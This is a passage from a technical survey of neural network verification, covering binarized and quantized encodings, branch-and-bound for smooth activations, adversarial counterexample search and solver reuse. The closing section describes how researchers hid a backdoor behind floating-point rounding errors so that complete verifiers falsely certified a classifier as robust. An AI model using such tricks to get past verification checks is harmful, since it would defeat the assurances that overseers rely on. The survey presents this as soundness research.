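The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so the threshold might as well be 1, and the real number disappears. Now let p1 stand for "x1 is +1", and define p2 and p3 in the same way. If c counts how many of the three statements "p1", "not p2" and "p3" are true, the sum equals 2c − 3. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the three are true. With v for "the output is +1", six clauses express this:

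- (not v or p1 or not p2), (not v or p1 or p3), (not v or not p2 or p3)
- (v or not p1 or p2), (v or not p1 or not p3), (v or p2 or not p3)

The first line requires at least two true statements whenever v is true. The second makes v true whenever two of them are.

Listing subsets like this is hopeless for larger neurons. One with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 would need about 2 × 10^29 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues instead use a sequential counter, which adds variables r(i, j) for "at least j of the first i statements are true". Each follows from earlier ones:

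r(i, j) is true if r(i−1, j) is true, or if statement i and r(i−1, j−1) are both true.

The same neuron then needs about 5,000 extra variables and a few clauses for each.

The formulas are still large, averaging about five million clauses for a network with 500 hidden neurons and 95.7% accuracy on MNIST. Narodytska and colleagues tested 200 images with a limit of 300 seconds each, letting every pixel change by one grey level. The SAT solver Glucose settled 180 of them, and an integer programming solver settled 130. A third method split the network in two after the first block of layers. It uses one half to generate values for the neurons at the split and the other half to check whether those values can be completed to a counterexample. If they can't, the check produces a reason that rules out other values as well. This method was usually faster, but it settled only 171 images.

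Proofs of robustness were common only for tiny changes. In a test on 200 images of digits with photographs in the background, the third method proved 138 robust to changes of one grey level, but only 21 to changes of three. It found counterexamples for 98 images at three levels, so the network itself was often not robust.

### Solvers and training for binarized networks

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that stores each neuron as a single constraint instead of encoding its count in clauses. The solver tracks how many of the neuron's statements are known to be true or false. For the neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50, the output must be +1 as soon as 50 statements are true, and −1 as soon as 51 are false. The solver can also work backwards from the output: if it is −1 and 49 statements are already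 true, all the others must be false. Jia and Rinard report that this made verification more than a hundred times as fast as with an unmodified SAT solver.

Changes to training saved even more time. Setting some weights to zero simplifies a binarized network. The usual method zeroes weights below a cutoff, which on a small MNIST network zeroed 84% of the weights in the third layer but only 16% in the first. Jia and Rinard instead trained a separate on/off mask for the weights, which zeroed between 83% and 92% in every layer. The share of zeros in the whole network hardly changed (84% instead of 81%), and accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point, to 97.35%, but the average solving time on 40 images fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds.

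For larger networks they also penalised high thresholds in training, because a neuron that switches after three true statements out of several hundred is easier to decide than one that switches after half of them. On a larger MNIST network, this lowered the average threshold from 148 to 2.7. The average solving time fell from 2,443 seconds, with some runs stopped at the one-hour limit, to 0.005 seconds. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on MNIST and by almost 19 on CIFAR-10, from 53.9% to 35.2%, but the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

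Jia and Rinard compared their results with those of Xiao and colleagues, who had trained ReLU networks for stability. These are the figures for the smaller of two architectures:

| Task | Binarized: standard / certified accuracy | Time per image | ReLU: standard / certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.4% / 89.3% | 0.016 s | 98.7% / 94.3% | 5.5 s |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 94.3% / 66.4% | 0.015 s | 97.3% / 80.7% | 7.1 s |
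| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 46.6% / 26.1% | 0.027 s | 61.1% / 45.9% | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 37.8% / 18.9% | 0.033 s | 40.5% / 20.3% | 61 s |

Jia and Rinard call the certified accuracy comparable in most cases. That is fair for the last row, but in the third row binarization loses almost 15 points of standard accuracy and 20 of certified accuracy. The speed ratios, from 338 to about 2,440 in this table, compare their solver with a mixed-integer method from 2018 and with times copied from the earlier paper. A current GPU verifier would probably narrow the speed gap.

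Rounding the input also accounts for part of the speed. In these adversarially trained networks, the first step rounds every pixel to a multiple of 2ε, so a pixel that may change by ε can usually take only two values after rounding. The solver then needs about one Boolean variable per pixel. Jia and Rinard found that the rounding had no noticeable effect on accuracy.

Exact verification also showed that the attacks were weak. The sign function's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training and attacks both need a smooth substitute. With the usual substitute, a CIFAR-10 network kept 22.8% accuracy under attack, but only 11.1% of the images were robust. Choosing the substitute that made attacks most successful raised the share of robust images to 20.1%, and adding the solver's counterexamples to the training data raised it to 22.6%.

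The competition's binarized benchmark contains three traffic-sign networks with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues list 45 queries for these networks, allowing up to 480 seconds for each. Two of the networks keep real-valued batch normalization and classify over 95% of the German test signs correctly. The third is binary throughout and reaches 81.5%, but it also receives smaller images, so the missing normalization may explain only part of the difference. Branch-and-bound also works on binarized networks because the sign function is constant on each side of zero, so splitting a neuron's input at zero fixes its output.

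### Why rounding needs its own proof

Quantized networks lie between binarized and real-valued ones. They typically use fixed-point numbers, in which an integer n stands for n/2^k, where k is the number of fractional bits. An eight-bit number with four fractional bits covers −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 1/16. The product of two such numbers has eight fractional bits, so the chip has to round it back to four and clip results that fall outside the range.

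A proof for the real-valued network doesn't cover any of this. Suppose the two-neuron network from the first section had the output

y = 0.35·a1 + 0.35·a2,

and the property were y ≤ 0.72. The largest value of a1 + a2 is 2, so the real maximum is 0.70 and the property holds. Now store the weight 0.35 with k fractional bits, and let the chip add the products exactly and round once at the end:

| Fractional bits | Stored weight | Largest y | y ≤ 0.72? |
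|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | violated |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | holds |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.75 | violated |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | violated |
| 5 | 0.34375 | 0.6875 | holds |

A property that holds for a quantized network can fail when the network uses more bits. The order of rounding and addition also matters. With two fractional bits, a chip that rounds each product before adding, with halves rounded up, computes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 at the input (1, 0.5), which violates the property.

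In *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (2020), Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed that quantization can destroy or create robustness, and that robustness does not consistently rise or fall with the number of bits. On an MNIST classifier, methods for real-valued networks often gave wrong results for the quantized versions.

A real-valued proof carries over to the quantized network if its margin is larger than the total rounding error. In the example the margin is 0.02, but with three bits the output is off by 0.05. NNV3's star sets for uncertain weights, described in the previous section, can be used to check such a margin, but they only account for the rounding of the weights.

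### Encoding the bits

Giacobbe and colleagues encoded the chip's arithmetic exactly, using an SMT solver's theory of bit-vectors. A bit-vector is a number with a fixed number of bits, and the theory defines addition, multiplication and shifts as hardware performs them. Rounding down by dropping the lowest four bits, for example, is a right shift by four places. The solver usually translates every operation into a circuit of Boolean gates and passes the result to a SAT solver. Multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes 64 AND gates and a row of adders. A layer contains thousands of multiplications, so the formulas grow quickly, although constant weights make the circuits smaller.

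Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that exact verification of quantized networks against bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, with no limit on time. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. The result is surprising because verifying a real-valued ReLU network and solving the specification on its own are both in NP.

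This hardness result has little bearing on ordinary eight-bit networks. For these, a counterexample with n inputs has 8n bits and can be checked by running the network, so the problem is in NP. The extra difficulty must come from very long numbers, whose length a specification can state in a few digits. The same paper describes ways to simplify the formulas, which sped up verification by up to three orders of magnitude.

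Integer programming is an alternative to bit-vectors. If s is the exact sum of the products, written as an integer, and n is the rounded result after dropping k bits, then

2^k·n ≤ s + 2^(k−1) ≤ 2^k·n + 2^k − 1.

If n is an integer, these two linear inequalities exactly describe rounding to the nearest value. ReLUs and clipping at the ends of the range need binary variables, as in the mixed-integer encodings above. *QVIP* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reduces verification to integer linear constraints in this way. The two approaches should suit different networks, because extra bits enlarge a bit-vector formula but tighten an integer program's relaxation by making each rounding error smaller.

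### When a split leaves a curve

With smooth activation functions, the list of cases is no longer finite. Replace both ReLUs in the two-neuron network with the logistic function σ from the section on NeVer, so that y = σ(z1) + σ(z2), where z1 and z2 again lie between −2 and 2. Bound propagation needs a straight line above the curve, and a tangent to its right-hand part will do. The tangent at z = 1 gives

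σ(z) ≤ 0.731 + 0.197·(z − 1),

and adding the two neurons gives y ≤ 1.462 + 0.393·(x1 − 1) ≤ 1.462. This is the true maximum, at the input (1, 0). The tangent at z = 2 is also valid but gives only 1.552. The tangent at 0 would be wrong, because it runs below the curve for negative z. A verifier can therefore treat the point of contact like the slope α of a ReLU's lower line and improve it by gradient steps within its valid range.

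Most networks also need splits, which affect smooth neurons differently from ReLUs. A ReLU whose input ranges from 0 to 5 is always on and needs no relaxation. A logistic function remains curved over the same range, and splitting at zero doesn't help because zero is already an endpoint. Splitting elsewhere produces shorter, flatter pieces, but each piece is still curved.

Products behave similarly. For x and y between −1 and 1, the best linear lower bounds on xy are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At (0, 0) both bounds equal −1, while the product is 0. In general, the largest error of the lower bounds is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. Splitting one range in half halves the error, but no finite number of splits removes it.

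### How GenBaB chooses its splits

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended α,β-CROWN to general nonlinear functions with a method called GenBaB. It splits the range of any value that enters a nonlinear function, at a point that depends on the function and the range. The best point minimises the total area between the function's upper and lower linear bounds over the two parts.

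Between 0 and 5, the straight line joining the endpoints of the logistic function is a lower bound, and the tangent at the midpoint is an upper bound. The area between them is 0.89. Splitting the interval at 2.5 and bounding each part the same way reduces the total area to 0.21. Splitting at about 2.05 instead reduces it to 0.18, because the curve bends more on the left.

Solving this problem at every split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it in advance. For each function in the network, it steps through pairs of bounds between −5 and 5 in small increments and stores the best split points in a table. During the search, it looks up the closest pair and splits in the middle if the table has no valid point. Preparing the table took about 50 seconds for a sigmoid network and over 12 minutes for a vision transformer, but the same table works for every query on that network.

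GenBaB also needs a rule for choosing which value to split. Its rule accounts for how a split changes the linear part of the bound, which BaBSR, the rule described earlier for ReLUs, ignores. While computing the first bounds, GenBaB stores a linear expression in the inputs for every candidate value. It then substitutes this expression to estimate the new bound without another pass through the lower layers. One split can also tighten the bounds on several functions if they share an input. In an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, the same memory value enters both a product and a tanh, so splitting it tightens both.

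Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 1/255. They removed the images that simple bound propagation could prove robust and those that an attack could break. These are the numbers proven out of 100, for networks of size 4 × 100 and with a limit of 300 seconds:

| Activation function | No splits | BaBSR rule, split in the middle | GenBaB's rule, split in the middle | Full GenBaB |
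|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

Choosing which neuron to split mattered more than choosing where to split it. The table of split points added a single proof for sigmoid and tanh, which fits the small gain in the example above. It added eight for GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU and used in many transformers. With 500 neurons per layer, full GenBaB proved only 24 sigmoid queries and 39 GeLU queries.

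GenBaB builds its bounds from a fixed set of simple functions, which can lose information. If it treated x² as the product of x and x, the bounds given earlier would allow −1 at x = 0. CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues for networks that control physical systems, encloses a whole function of several variables between two surfaces made of flat pieces. It starts with one linear bound above and one below, and splitting the input region replaces them with tighter bounds on each side of the split. Splitting only brings the bounds closer to the original surfaces, so if those are too far from the function, the tool needs a finer grid.

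### What "complete" means for smooth functions

In principle, a complete verifier always reaches an exact verdict for ReLU, binarized and quantized networks, because it has finitely many cases to check. For smooth networks, branch-and-bound is generally complete only in the limit, as the ranges shrink and the relaxation error approaches zero. If the property holds with some margin, a search whose bounds converge in this way will eventually prove it. If the true maximum exactly equals the property's threshold, the search may never end, like NeVer's loop.

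A weaker guarantee avoids endless runs. Gao, Avigad and Clarke introduced δ-complete procedures in 2012 for formulas with smooth functions over bounded ranges. Given a tolerance δ > 0, such a procedure always stops with one of two answers. For a property y ≤ c, these are

- "unsat", which means that no input gives an output above c, or
- "δ-sat", which means that some input gives an output above c − δ.

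An "unsat" answer is an exact proof, but a "δ-sat" answer may be a false alarm. On the logistic version of the two-neuron network, y ≤ 1.463 is true, since the maximum is about 1.4621. With δ = 0.001, a solver may still answer "δ-sat" and return the input (1, 0). For a property y ≤ c, both answers are allowed if the maximum lies between c − δ and c, so the procedure never has to resolve an exact tie. A smaller δ leaves fewer such cases, but solving usually takes longer.

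GenBaB has no such tolerance. It searches until it has proved every subproblem or runs out of time.

### Vision transformers and power networks

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from them. Unlike an ordinary layer, whose weights are constant, an attention layer computes its weights from the input. It multiplies pairs of vectors to get scores and applies the softmax function, which divides each score's exponential by the sum of all the exponentials. It then multiplies the results by other values that also depend on the input. The relaxation errors from these steps compound.

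The α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with two such networks to the competition and made them small enough to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, they have two and three layers, three attention heads each, and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Standard vision transformers have tens of millions of parameters, and language models, which also use attention, can be a million times the size of the benchmark networks. The team also replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. Layer normalization divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input, while batch normalization uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Each of the 200 queries uses ε = 1/255 and has a time limit of 100 seconds. The team left out images for which an attack could find a counterexample or simple bounds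 could prove robustness.

Shi and colleagues report results for four transformers of this kind, with one or two layers and three or six heads. DeepT is an earlier verifier for transformers that doesn't split:

| Network | Queries | DeepT | α,β-CROWN without splits | Splits on ReLUs only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
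| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting clearly helps, but nearly all the gain comes from splitting the ReLUs that these networks also contain. Splits on products, exponentials and divisions added only one or two proofs per network. The results therefore don't show how well GenBaB would do on transformers that use GeLU instead of ReLU.

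These other splits mattered more in ML4ACOPF, a benchmark from electrical engineering. Its networks take the power demand at different points of a grid and predict how the power plants should run. The plan must satisfy physical and technical constraints, such as power balance at every node and load limits on each line. The benchmark's designers added the formulas for these constraints to the network because the competition's specification format could not express trigonometric functions. The verifier therefore has to handle sines, sigmoids, products and squares as well as ReLUs.

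The benchmark's 2023 version had 23 queries. An attack found a counterexample to one, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 16 without splits. When it split only ReLUs, it proved 18 with filtered smart branching and 21 with its own branching rule. By 2026 the benchmark had grown to 69 queries on nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters.

A proof on this benchmark guarantees that, for all demands close to one reference case, the predicted plan breaks a given type of constraint by no more than a set threshold. It doesn't guarantee that the plan meets the constraint exactly or is economical. The designers chose the demand ranges and thresholds so that a simple attack finds no violation, and they note that the changes in demand don't exactly match physical laws.

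## Counterexample search, parallel solving and reuse of earlier work

Most verifiers attack the network before they attempt a proof, because a single counterexample settles a query, whereas a proof has to cover every input. A step of an attack takes about as long as a step of training, so a failed attack wastes little time. In the ACAS Xu running times that Ladner and colleagues list, α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for each of six violated queries in under half a second, while its proofs for similar queries took about two seconds.

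### Following the gradient

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Pick a random point in the input box.
2. Compute the gradient, which shows how each input coordinate affects the output condition.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
4. Move any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge, and repeat from step 2.

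If the attack finds nothing after a set number of steps, it restarts from another random point.

On the two-neuron network, the attack can find a counterexample to the false property y ≤ 1.9 in two steps. It starts at (0.2, 0.5), where only the first neuron is on, and a step of 0.4 takes it to (0.6, 0.9). The next step leads to (1, 1.3), which is outside the square, so the attack moves the point back to (1, 1), where the output is 2. Like Sherlock's climb, the attack can't move if it starts in the quarter of the square where both neurons are off. Restarts solve this problem here, since the probability that ten random starts all land in that quarter is about one in a million.

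On larger networks, the share of useful starting points can be much smaller, and it varies a lot between queries. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a method that samples inputs without using gradients. In 100 runs on each of several ACAS Xu networks that violate the same property, the method needed about 36 samples on one network and about 70,000 on another, where four runs found nothing. It still found most violations orders of magnitude faster than the complete verifiers nnenum and Neurify.

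Verifiers can also continue to run adversarial attacks during the search. The branch-and-bound verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) first runs a 40-step PGD attack. During the search, it tests whether the input at which each relaxed bound is worst is a counterexample. It also repeatedly runs a second attack with random step sizes and momentum, which it stops early if success looks unlikely.

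### Attacking properties other than robustness

Most published attacks look for an input that changes a classifier's prediction. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer made these attacks usable for other properties. Their tool DNNF translates a property into a set of robustness problems. *DNNV* (2021), which describes the framework DNNF builds on, proves that such a translation preserves the answer.

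The translation rewrites the negated property as a list of alternatives, each a set of linear inequalities that must all hold. For each alternative, it appends a few layers to the network so that the extended network has two outputs, and the first is larger than the second except at counterexamples. An attack can then treat the two outputs as class scores and try to change the prediction.

Suppose that the two-neuron network must never output 1.5 or more when x2 is at least 0.5. The extra layers can compute

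s = ReLU(1.5 − y) + ReLU(0.5 − x2),

and the two class scores are s and 0. Since s is zero only if both inequalities hold, the first class loses its lead exactly at the counterexamples. At (0.6, 0.2), y is 1.2 and s is 0.6. One step of 0.3 along the gradient leads to (0.9, 0.5), where y is 1.8 and s is 0.

The example relates an input to an output, and ordinary robustness attacks can't handle such relations. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists them among the properties that DNNF supports. DNNF only looks for counterexamples, so it can't prove that a property holds. Engineers have also used it on systems that are not neural networks. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a network learns a system's behaviour from data, and DNNF then attacks the network. A counterexample for the network may not be one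 for the real system, because the two may behave differently.

### Searching where gradients fail

The order in which a verifier checks the wrong classes also affects how soon it finds a counterexample. A robustness query for ten classes consists of nine smaller queries, one for each wrong class. Eager falsification starts with the class that seems most likely to yield a counterexample. If each check takes a minute and only one wrong class is reachable, this can reduce the time from nine minutes to one. Changing the order doesn't affect soundness or completeness, but it saves no work if the image is robust, because the verifier still has to rule out all nine classes.

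Other methods search the network's linear pieces. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimised directly over these pieces and found adversarial changes up to 9% smaller than those of a leading attack in 17 of 18 experiments.

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns a verifier into an attack called BaB-Attack. Gradient attacks can get stuck at a local optimum that is not a counterexample. BaB-Attack instead searches over the on/off states of neurons.

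An ordinary verifier usually splits the subproblem with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree. BaB-Attack tries to get deep into the tree quickly, where most neurons are fixed. It splits several levels at once, bounds all the resulting subproblems on a GPU, and discards those that can't contain a counterexample. From the rest it draws a limited number at random, with a preference for bad bounds. If LB is the lower bound on the margin by which the correct class wins, each subproblem gets the weight

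e^(−0.1·LB) if LB is negative, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if three subproblems have lower bounds of 1, −2 and −12, the first is safe, and a single draw has a 27% chance of picking the second and a 73% chance of picking the third.

BaB-Attack passes the most promising subproblems to a mixed-integer solver on the CPU before all their neurons are fixed. It also keeps a pool of inputs that came close to being counterexamples, found by attacks that need little compute. The solver can take the activation pattern of one of these inputs, free some of its neurons, and search the neighbouring patterns. BaB-Attack also uses the neuron states these inputs share to help choose which neurons to fix.

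Zhang and colleagues report that BaB-Attack finds counterexamples that attacks on the input miss, and is about ten times as fast as giving the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. They concentrated on hard cases, which Zhang's talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* defines as queries that no verifier can prove and for which neither 1,000 steps of PGD from 500 starting points nor AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, finds a counterexample. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN. It is too slow to use as a first attack, but it can help with queries that would otherwise remain undecided.

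### How far a simple tool gets

SuperSimple, the minimal tool described earlier, shows how much one can achieve with PGD and bound propagation alone. Its totals in the 2026 competition exaggerate how far it trails α,β-CROWN, because it has results for only 16 of the 24 main-track benchmarks. On those 16, the results in the report by Ladner and colleagues add up as follows:

| Benchmarks | Violations: SuperSimple | Violations: α,β-CROWN | Proofs: SuperSimple | Proofs: α,β-CROWN |
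|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench | 34 | 95 | 42 | 64 |
| the other 13 | 311 | 330 | 341 | 1,125 |
| total | 1,007 | 1,087 | 544 | 1,607 |

On the 13 ordinary benchmarks in the third row, SuperSimple found 94% as many violations as the winner but only 30% as many proofs. The proof figure is low partly because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks had removed all queries that plain CROWN could prove. SuperSimple proved nothing there, while α,β-CROWN proved 266 properties. Without these two benchmarks, the proof figure rises to 40%.

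Most of the violations that SuperSimple missed were in the two benchmarks designed to test verifiers. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from PGD. SuperSimple found none of them, and α,β-CROWN found 45.

A complete search is therefore mainly worth the computation for proofs and for the few counterexamples that gradient-based search misses. Even for proofs, it isn't always needed. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121. Splitting doesn't explain all of the remaining gap either, because α,β-CROWN has tighter bounding methods and used a GPU, while SuperSimple ran on CPU cores.

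### Dividing a query among processor cores

Once a verifier has split a query, it can solve the parts independently, each on its own processor core. But some parts take far longer than others, which leaves cores idle. If a query's four parts take 70, 10, 10 and 10 minutes, four cores need 70 minutes, compared with 100 on one core, and three of the four are idle for the last hour.

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, dealt with this by adding a scheme called Split-and-Conquer to Marabou. Each part has a time limit. If a core can't solve its part in time, it splits the part further and returns the pieces, with a longer limit, to a shared queue. In the example, with a limit of just over 10 minutes, the cores would finish three parts and split the fourth into four pieces. If these took 17.5 minutes each, the whole query would take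 about 28 minutes, including the failed first attempt at the hard part.

Split-and-Conquer can halve input ranges or fix neurons. For neurons, it uses a number called polarity,

(u + l) / (u − l),

which lies between −1 and 1 for an unstable neuron. A neuron with a range from −2 to 2 has polarity 0, and one with a range from −1 to 9 has polarity 0.8. The scheme prefers early neurons with polarity near zero, because their two halves are more likely to be equally difficult.

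If the total work stays the same, 64 cores can make a proof at most 64 times as fast, which is enough for only six more levels of splits in a tree that doubles at each level. The total time also can't be shorter than the time needed for the slowest part, and separate solvers may repeat work because they don't share intermediate results. In the star-set experiments described earlier, for example, the exact method on 90 cores was only about 19 times as fast as Reluplex. For violated queries, the speed-up can exceed the number of cores, because one core may quickly find a counterexample in a part that a single-core search would have reached last.

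This scheme lets each part follow its own sequence of steps, which simplex and mixed-integer solvers require and batching on a GPU does not allow. In the 2026 competition, a machine with 64 processor cores cost the same as one with a GPU, and the eight highest-ranked tools all ran on GPU machines. But NNV, in fifth place, used the GPU only for its statistical mode and computed its proofs on the processor.

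### Reusing work within a query and between queries

Neighbouring subproblems differ in only one or two splits, so a verifier rarely has to start from scratch. It can keep the parent's bounds, since they remain valid in both halves, and start further gradient steps from the parent's slopes and multipliers. A simplex solver can likewise continue from its last solution after a bound changes.

Some facts also carry over between queries. If a network is robust at ε = 0.05, it is robust at every smaller ε, and a counterexample at distance 0.03 also disproves robustness at every larger ε. A clause learned for one input box remains valid for any smaller box inside it if the output condition stays the same. It may be invalid for a larger box, because the extra inputs can produce combinations of neuron states that the clause excludes.

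Reusing earlier work is harder when the network changes, since all the old bounds may be wrong. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which reuses the old search tree instead. The tree's final subproblems still cover every input, because each neuron in the new network is also either on or off, so IVAN starts from them and recomputes their bounds.

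For the property y ≤ 2.5, the search described earlier ended with three subproblems. If the output changes to y = 1.05·a1 + 0.95·a2, their new bounds are:

| Subproblem | Old bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | 2 | 1.9 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 2 | 2.1 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2 | 2.1 |

Three bounds prove the property, whereas a new search would need five. If one of the three had been too weak, the verifier would have split that subproblem further.

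As with BMiner, skipping the upper part of the tree avoids at most about half of the bound computations. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the old bounds and uses the old results to choose new splits. Ugare and colleagues report an average speed-up of 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. They tested changes that leave most of the network's behaviour intact, such as rounding the weights. After extensive retraining, the old splits may be poor choices, and the old tree can be larger than one built from scratch. If the number of neurons changes, the old tree may not fit the new network.

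A verifier can also reuse one proof for many inputs to the same network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) uses a shared certificate, which is a proof that a set of values at a middle layer always leads to the right output. If a later query's values at that layer all lie in the set, the proof is finished. For y ≤ 2.5, one such set is the box where a1 and a2 are at most 1.2, since their sum is then at most 2.4. For ε = 0.1 around the input (0.5, 0.3), a1 is at most 1 and a2 at most 0.4, so the certificate applies. Around (0.9, 0.5), a1 can reach 1.6, so the verifier has to continue even though the property holds.

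Shared certificates work best when many queries produce similar values, for example when small patches cover different parts of the same image. If few queries fall inside the stored sets, computing and checking the sets takes more time than it saves.

Compositional verification applies a similar idea to a single query. The verifier cuts the network in two and chooses a set A of values at the cut. It proves that the first half only produces values in A, and that the second half meets the property for every value in A. Each proof involves a smaller network, so it needs less memory.

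Whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of A. Suppose the two-neuron network is cut after the ReLUs and A is the box in which each neuron ranges from 0 to 2. The second half can then output 4, so the proof fails. Adding the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 2 to A would fix this, but proving that inequality for the first half is as hard as the original problem. A violation found in the second half also may not occur in the full network, because the first half may never produce the values that cause it.

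Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, refine the assumption A step by step when a proof fails. They report that their tool, CoVeNN, verified nearly seven times as many problems as leading verifiers on seven networks. CoVeNN is designed mainly to reduce memory use, so the gain is probably much smaller on networks that already fit in memory.

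### When to stop and which settings to use

Even with these methods, some queries time out. In Kaulen's test of certified image classifiers, described earlier, 2,994 of 60,000 queries reached the 1,000-second limit without a verdict, using about 832 hours of computing in total.

Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-Based Neural Network Verification*, try to reduce the time wasted on runs that time out. They train a model to predict, from measurements taken during a run, whether the verifier will finish in the time it has left. If a timeout seems likely, the verifier stops and returns "unknown". They report that this cut total running time by 64% on average, with a comparable number of queries certified. A wrong prediction can't produce a false proof, but it can stop a run that would have produced a valid one. The model also needs data from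 earlier runs, and its predictions may be poor for networks unlike those it was trained on.

Better settings might solve some of these queries instead. A user of α,β-CROWN has to choose, among other things, a splitting rule, a batch size, the number of gradient steps and whether to use mixed-integer programming. Kaulen and Hoos (2026) automate this choice in *Automated Algorithm Configuration of α,β-CROWN*. Automatic configuration treats the choice as an optimisation problem. A program tries different combinations of settings on a set of training queries, drops those that do badly, and runs the promising ones more often.

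This also takes a lot of computing. Trying 200 combinations on 50 queries, at a minute per run, takes about 167 hours. If the best combination saves 20 seconds per query, it takes 30,000 similar queries to recover that time. That may be reasonable for someone who verifies whole test sets, but not for someone with a handful of properties. Settings chosen for one family of networks may also work poorly on another, so the training queries should resemble the later ones.

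Tuning also makes competition results harder to interpret, because they reflect the developers' choice of settings as well as the quality of the algorithm. NeuralSAT's team says it did not tune the tool for individual benchmarks, yet the tool solved 83% as many queries as α,β-CROWN. The organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

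## Numerical errors, software bugs and checkable proofs

The soundness theorems for complete verifiers assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Most verifiers and networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation. A double-precision number has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. That is too few to represent 10^20 + 2,020, so the sum is rounded to 10^20. The computer therefore evaluates 10^20 + 2,020 − 10^20 as 0, but it evaluates 10^20 − 10^20 + 2,020 as 2,020.

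Rounding can make a "holds" verdict wrong in two ways. The verifier may make a rounding error in its own calculation, or the deployed network may compute a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed. Programming mistakes can also produce false proofs.

### A backdoor behind a rounding error

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed a network to exploit rounding errors in MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier described earlier. In its simplest form, the network has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes

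A = ReLU(x − 0.5),  B = ReLU(1 − 3A),  C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight such as 10^17. For x up to 0.5, B is 1 and C is ω − ω + 1 = 1, so the network chooses the first class. Just above 0.5, C drops to 0 and the network chooses the second class. But a solver that calculates ω + 1 − ω loses the 1 and gets C = 0 everywhere, as if the first class did not exist.

Zombori and colleagues used MIPVerify to check whether any input in the whole range is classified differently from x = 0.75. Such inputs exist, but MIPVerify incorrectly reported that there were none for all 8,500 parameter combinations they tried, with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK).

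A weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, but spreading ω over 20 or 50 extra layers disguises it. For ω = 2^54, typical weights are then only about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. The disguised networks fooled MIPVerify with all three solvers in at least 92% of cases at that value, and in every case at larger values.

They then built the switch into an MNIST classifier as a backdoor. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network shifts its prediction by one digit. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so at ε = 0.1 an attacker can always activate the backdoor, and no image is robust. MIPVerify should have reported that 100% of the test images were misclassified or not robust, but it reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original classifier.

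In preliminary tests, other verifiers also gave wrong results on the backdoored classifier. Neurify reported all 1,000 images as safe, nnenum 180 of 980, and RefinePoly 33 of 980. An ordinary gradient attack found the backdoor for more than 30% of the images, but a trigger made of several pixels hid the backdoor from attacks as well.

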